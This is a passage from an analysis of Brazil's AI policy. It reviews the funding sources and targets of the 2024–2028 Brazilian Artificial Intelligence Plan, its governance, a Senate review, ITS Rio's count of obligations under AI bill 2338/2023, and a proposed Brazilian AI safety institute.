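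Penna presented the PBIA as an improvement on the EBIA, with five axes instead of nine, more concrete actions and explicit governance, but it did not replace the EBIA. Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), the Senate's review of national AI policy, treats the EBIA as the strategic half of the policy and the PBIA as the executive half, and lists the EBIA as part of the policy's current legal basis. This roughly follows the sequence in the ministry's March 2021 rule.

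The PBIA has no counterpart to the EBIA's public security axis. Public security appears in its text as an area for quick projects, but the final list includes no projects in that area. Readers still have to look in the 2021 strategy for what the government intends to do about police use of facial recognition.

### Where the money comes from

The *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (MCTI and CGEE, 2025, final version in English) divides R$23.03 billion for 2024 to 2028 between five axes of longer-term "structuring actions" and "immediate impact actions". The latter are small projects that should show results within about a year.

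| Part of the plan | Planned investment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and AI development | R$5.79 billion | 25.2% |
| Diffusion, training and qualification | R$1.15 billion | 5.0% |
| AI for public services | R$1.76 billion | 7.6% |
| AI for business innovation | R$13.79 billion | 59.9% |
| Regulation and governance | R$103 million | 0.4% |
| Immediate impact actions | R$435 million | 1.9% |

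This partly answers Steibel's complaint about where to allocate resources. Universities and companies can now see which areas the government favours, and business comes first by a wide margin.

The sources of the money make the total less impressive. Valadares broke it down as follows:

- R$12.72 billion in credit, from the national science fund (FNDCT), the innovation agency Finep, the development bank BNDES and others
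- R$5.57 billion in FNDCT money that recipients do not have to repay
- R$2.90 billion from the annual federal budget
- R$1.06 billion from the private sector
- R$0.43 billion from state-owned companies
- R$0.36 billion from other sources

Loans make up 55% of the plan, and the government will lend that much only if enough companies want to borrow for AI projects. One action, AI for the goals of Brazil's industrial policy, accounts for R$9.1 billion, or 40% of the plan. A table on the federal government's website shows that this action receives none of the FNDCT's non-repayable money.

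Valadares labelled the R$2.90 billion from the budget a projection that the government still had to confirm each year. The non-repayable FNDCT money is a clearer improvement on the EBIA. By August 2025 the ministry had added the PBIA to the fund's investment plan and created an FNDCT programme for AI.

### Targets, and the teacher-training laboratories

MCTI and CGEE wrote that each structuring action would have a goal with "specific and measurable objectives with defined deadlines". The annexes to the final version describe each action, the challenge behind it and its expected impacts, but include no such objectives, funding amounts or responsible bodies.

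The ministry has targets and has shown them in presentations. In slides for the Senate, Valadares gave figures for the plan's action on training teachers, which corresponds to one in EBIA. The government would create 27 interdisciplinary laboratories where teachers learn to use and teach AI, and expand 20 existing ones, at a cost of R$19 million. For the same action, the published plan lists only the "creation and expansion" of laboratories.

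The figures improve on the EBIA's wording because an auditor could count the laboratories in 2028 and say whether the government had kept its promise. But R$19 million for 47 laboratories is about R$400,000 each over five years, and all of it comes from the federal budget, the part of the funding that needs yearly confirmation. There is also no target for how many teachers the laboratories should train. Valadares's August 2025 list of results and forthcoming launches for the training axis did not include the laboratories.

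Other targets vary in quality:

- The government would create at least 5,000 places on AI degree courses within three years, with R$183 million. This is easy to check.
- It wanted 85% of Brazilians to say in an opinion poll that they understood AI well, within two years. This is measurable, but people may say so without knowing much.
- For AI scholarships, with R$194 million for study in Brazil and R$152 million for doctorates abroad, the slides leave the targets to the agencies that award them.

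### Who oversees the plan

The PBIA comes under the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation, which a presidential decree established in 2024. In 2025 the committee set up a working group to run the plan, with ten ministries or presidential offices and five public funding bodies. MCTI coordinates the group, which must monitor progress, propose changes, write a work plan each year and report annually to the committee's executive and to the science council.

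The education and justice ministries have seats on the interministerial committee, which corrects a weakness of the EBIA's governance committee. The health ministry does not, even though health accounts for 13 of the 27 immediate actions in the final plan. Companies, universities and civil society have no seats either, despite the plan's promise of "participatory governance". The committee advises the president but cannot give orders to ministries.

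### Progress by August 2025

Valadares reported that the government had delivered or started 31% of the plan's actions and would launch another 48% in the second half of 2025. The first figure doesn't show how many actions had been delivered and how many had only been started, but some individual results are clearer.

The research council CNPq was supporting seven national AI institutes, against a target of four by 2028. Finep had lent R$5.7 billion to 787 AI projects. The plan aimed to train 115,000 civil servants by 2026, and 12,000 had taken part. The government was working on six of the 25 AI solutions it was due to create by the same year. The ministry had promised a supercomputer among the world's five most powerful, and so far it had upgraded an existing machine, Santos Dumont, which reached 107th place.

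As with the EBIA, some of this was existing work. The ministry counted R$125 million that CNPq had given to 808 research projects, but the money came from two general funding calls in which AI projects made up about 8% of the proposals. A call specifically for AI was still to come. Ten of the 27 immediate actions were projects that Finep was already supporting.

No comparable totals for 2026 appear to be public. The Senate review found in December 2025 that the government had no public dashboard linking its AI spending to the plan's targets and results.

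### The Senate review

Marcos Pontes, who signed the EBIA as minister in 2021, was by now a senator and the rapporteur for this review. The report attributes the strategy to the ministry and does not mention his part in it. He also chaired the science committee's 22 October hearing on the PBIA, which was held to inform the review, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025).

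Pontes's report was critical despite the conflict of interest. He assessed the EBIA and the PBIA together against nine criteria, including objectives, monitoring, budgeting and coordination. He judged that the policy partially met eight of them and insufficiently met the ninth, risk management. He found no quantified targets, no baselines, no set of key indicators and no formal matrix showing which body was responsible for what. The audit court had made several of the same criticisms of the EBIA alone in 2022.

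Pontes's finding on targets was too sweeping. It fits the published plan, but the ministry had shown the Senate targets for laboratories, degree places and training courses. The review also says there is no mention of periodic progress reports, although the working group must write one every year. Pontes was more convincing on responsibility, because naming 15 members of a working group does not establish which of them is accountable if the teacher-training laboratories never open.

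The review ends with six recommendations to the president:

- a public dashboard of AI indicators, broken down by region and population group
- funding over several years for the applied AI research centres, tied to targets
- training programmes in federal institutes and state universities, with priority for the north, north-east and centre-west
- a permanent interministerial body to coordinate AI policy
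- further rules on auditing algorithms and assessing their impact
- incentives for companies whose AI products follow ethical standards and work with other systems

These are suggestions, and the president does not have to follow them.

### ITS Rio's study of the plan and the AI bill

Bill 2338/2023 would regulate AI according to risk, with stricter duties for systems that could do more harm. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. On 26 June 2025, ITS Rio published *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a study of how the bill would affect the PBIA. The study lists no individual authors, so its conclusions should be attributed to ITS Rio rather than to Souza.

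The institute had earlier counted 68 obligations in the bill, compared with 43 in the European Union's AI Act, on which Brazilian legislators had drawn. Of the 68, 14 apply to any use of AI, 31 to high-risk uses, nine to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and 14 to the public sector. The institute then decided which of these groups applied to each of the 37 immediate actions in the version of the plan it was using, and added up the obligations.

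| Type of use | Maximum obligations | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 14 | 3 |
| Private, generative | 23 | 1 |
| Public | 28 | 9 |
| Public, generative | 37 | 4 |
| Public, high-risk | 59 | 14 |
| Public, high-risk, generative | 68 | 6 |

By this count, 20 of the 37 actions (54%) are high-risk, including ten of the 13 in health and half of the eight in education. One is a R$500,000-a-year system to predict which pupils are likely to leave school, which could carry up to 59 obligations. Another is a R$2.5 million tool to transcribe remote medical consultations in the public health service, which could carry up to 68. Even a chatbot for Brazilians who need consular help abroad could carry 37.

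ITS Rio concluded that Congress and the government were contradicting each other, because the plan was meant to speed up the adoption of AI and the bill would slow it down. It pointed out that the PBIA had set aside no money for complying with the bill. It also warned that heavier duties on public bodies could widen inequality, because private providers would find it easier to offer similar services.

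### Does the count hold up?

ITS Rio acknowledges that the totals are upper limits. The institute added together all the duties that the bill divides among those who develop, distribute and use an AI system, so a hospital that buys a transcription tool would not necessarily have to meet all 68 obligations.

The risk categories are also uncertain. ITS Rio notes that nobody can know which systems will count as high-risk until the law is in force and someone has assessed them, and says it chose the more cautious reading. It did not apply that reading consistently. It classed the transcription tool as high-risk because the tool might assist diagnosis, and it also classed software that checks invoices for school food as high-risk. But it did not do the same for an AI system that detects abnormalities in the retina, which seems a much clearer case than the transcription tool.

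The public-sector duties raise a similar problem. The institute says that these duties apply mainly to high-risk systems, yet it applies all 14 to every public project, including the consular chatbot. It also treats an application that predicts heart disease in customers of private health plans as a public-sector use, without explaining why.

Even an accurate count of obligations would not measure the burden of complying with them. Keeping a record and testing a system before release each count as one obligation, although the second could cost far more. Some duties may overlap with what the data protection law (LGPD) already requires, and the June study does not separate these from new ones. The count is also a weak basis for comparison with Europe, since a lawyer who reads one article as three duties will get a higher total than one who reads it as one.

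Ten of the actions that ITS Rio tested are not among the 27 immediate actions in the final PBIA. Leaving those ten out would strengthen the institute's case, because 17 of the remaining 27 (63%) are high-risk by its own classification. But the immediate actions account for only 1.9% of the plan's money. The study does not cover the supercomputer, the scholarships or the loans to industry, so it cannot show that the bill conflicts with the plan as a whole.

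ITS Rio's point about the missing money still holds. A school project with R$500,000 a year could struggle to pay for testing, documentation and monitoring, whether the law contains 40 obligations or 68. But the institute did not estimate the cost, so it is hard to say whether the bill would delay such projects or only make them somewhat more expensive.

### The case for the bill

Pontes makes the opposite argument in the Senado Federal review, although the review does not mention ITS Rio's study. He calls ethics and effectiveness complementary. If the government uses AI without protecting people's rights, he argues, it will face public rejection and lawsuits that could halt the projects anyway. He worries most about the public health service, where a faulty algorithm could cause deaths. He also thinks the lack of a settled law discourages investment, and he urges Congress to pass the bill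 quickly without making it too rigid.

This is a good answer to the institute's habit of calling every obligation a "brake". The study counts the duties but not the harm they might prevent, such as a system wrongly flagging a pupil or missing a cancer. Another reason to ask more of public bodies is that nobody can choose a different tax authority, whereas a patient can sometimes change private clinics. But Pontes does not show that the bill's particular duties are the right ones, or that a small public project could afford them.

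One of the PBIA's axes supports the development of AI rules, and MCTI and CGEE list compliance with the LGPD among the plan's premises, so the plan does not treat regulation as an obstacle. The government could therefore add compliance costs to each project's budget to reduce the conflict without weakening the bill.

The obligations may still change. On 9 June 2026 the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote, saying that the text was still in preparation and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* adds that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described him as the bill's rapporteur on 25 August,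 during an election campaign.

### The institute's proposal for governance

In 2025, ITS Rio also proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" for Brazil. CEBRI, the Brazilian Center for International Relations, supported the writing of the proposal and published it, and Microsoft paid part of the cost.

The model was the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States, Japan and others had set up since November 2023 to study and test advanced AI systems. ITS Rio thought these institutes had concentrated too much on risk. It wanted the Brazilian version to give equal attention to how the country could benefit from AI, and to adapt existing testing methods instead of inventing its own. Technical experts would lead it, and it would connect research centres in Brazil with similar institutes abroad.

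The new body would advise but have no power to make or enforce rules. In 2020 the institute had tentatively described an authority that would supervise as well as advise. The 2025 proposal leaves supervision to the regulatory system in Bill 2338/2023 and to existing bodies such as the data protection agency.

ITS Rio was more concerned about independence. It argued that when a single party runs an organisation, a change of policy can quickly reshape it, and it suggested two ways to avoid this. An independent centre could share control between government, companies, researchers and civil society, but officials would find it harder to take part formally. The government could instead run the institute with the others, but finding money from outside the state would be difficult. Industry funding would also put independence at risk, and Microsoft's contribution to the proposal is a small example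 of why the funding rules would matter.

The PBIA already includes a similar body, a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI, which would research the risks, security and reliability of AI systems. The government plans to give it R$40 million in non-repayable FNDCT funding. Building the institute's ideas about shared control into that centre would probably be easier than founding a second organisation, and would avoid the duplication ITS Rio warned about. Neither body would decide who must carry out the PBIA's other actions, since an adviser cannot assign work to ministries.
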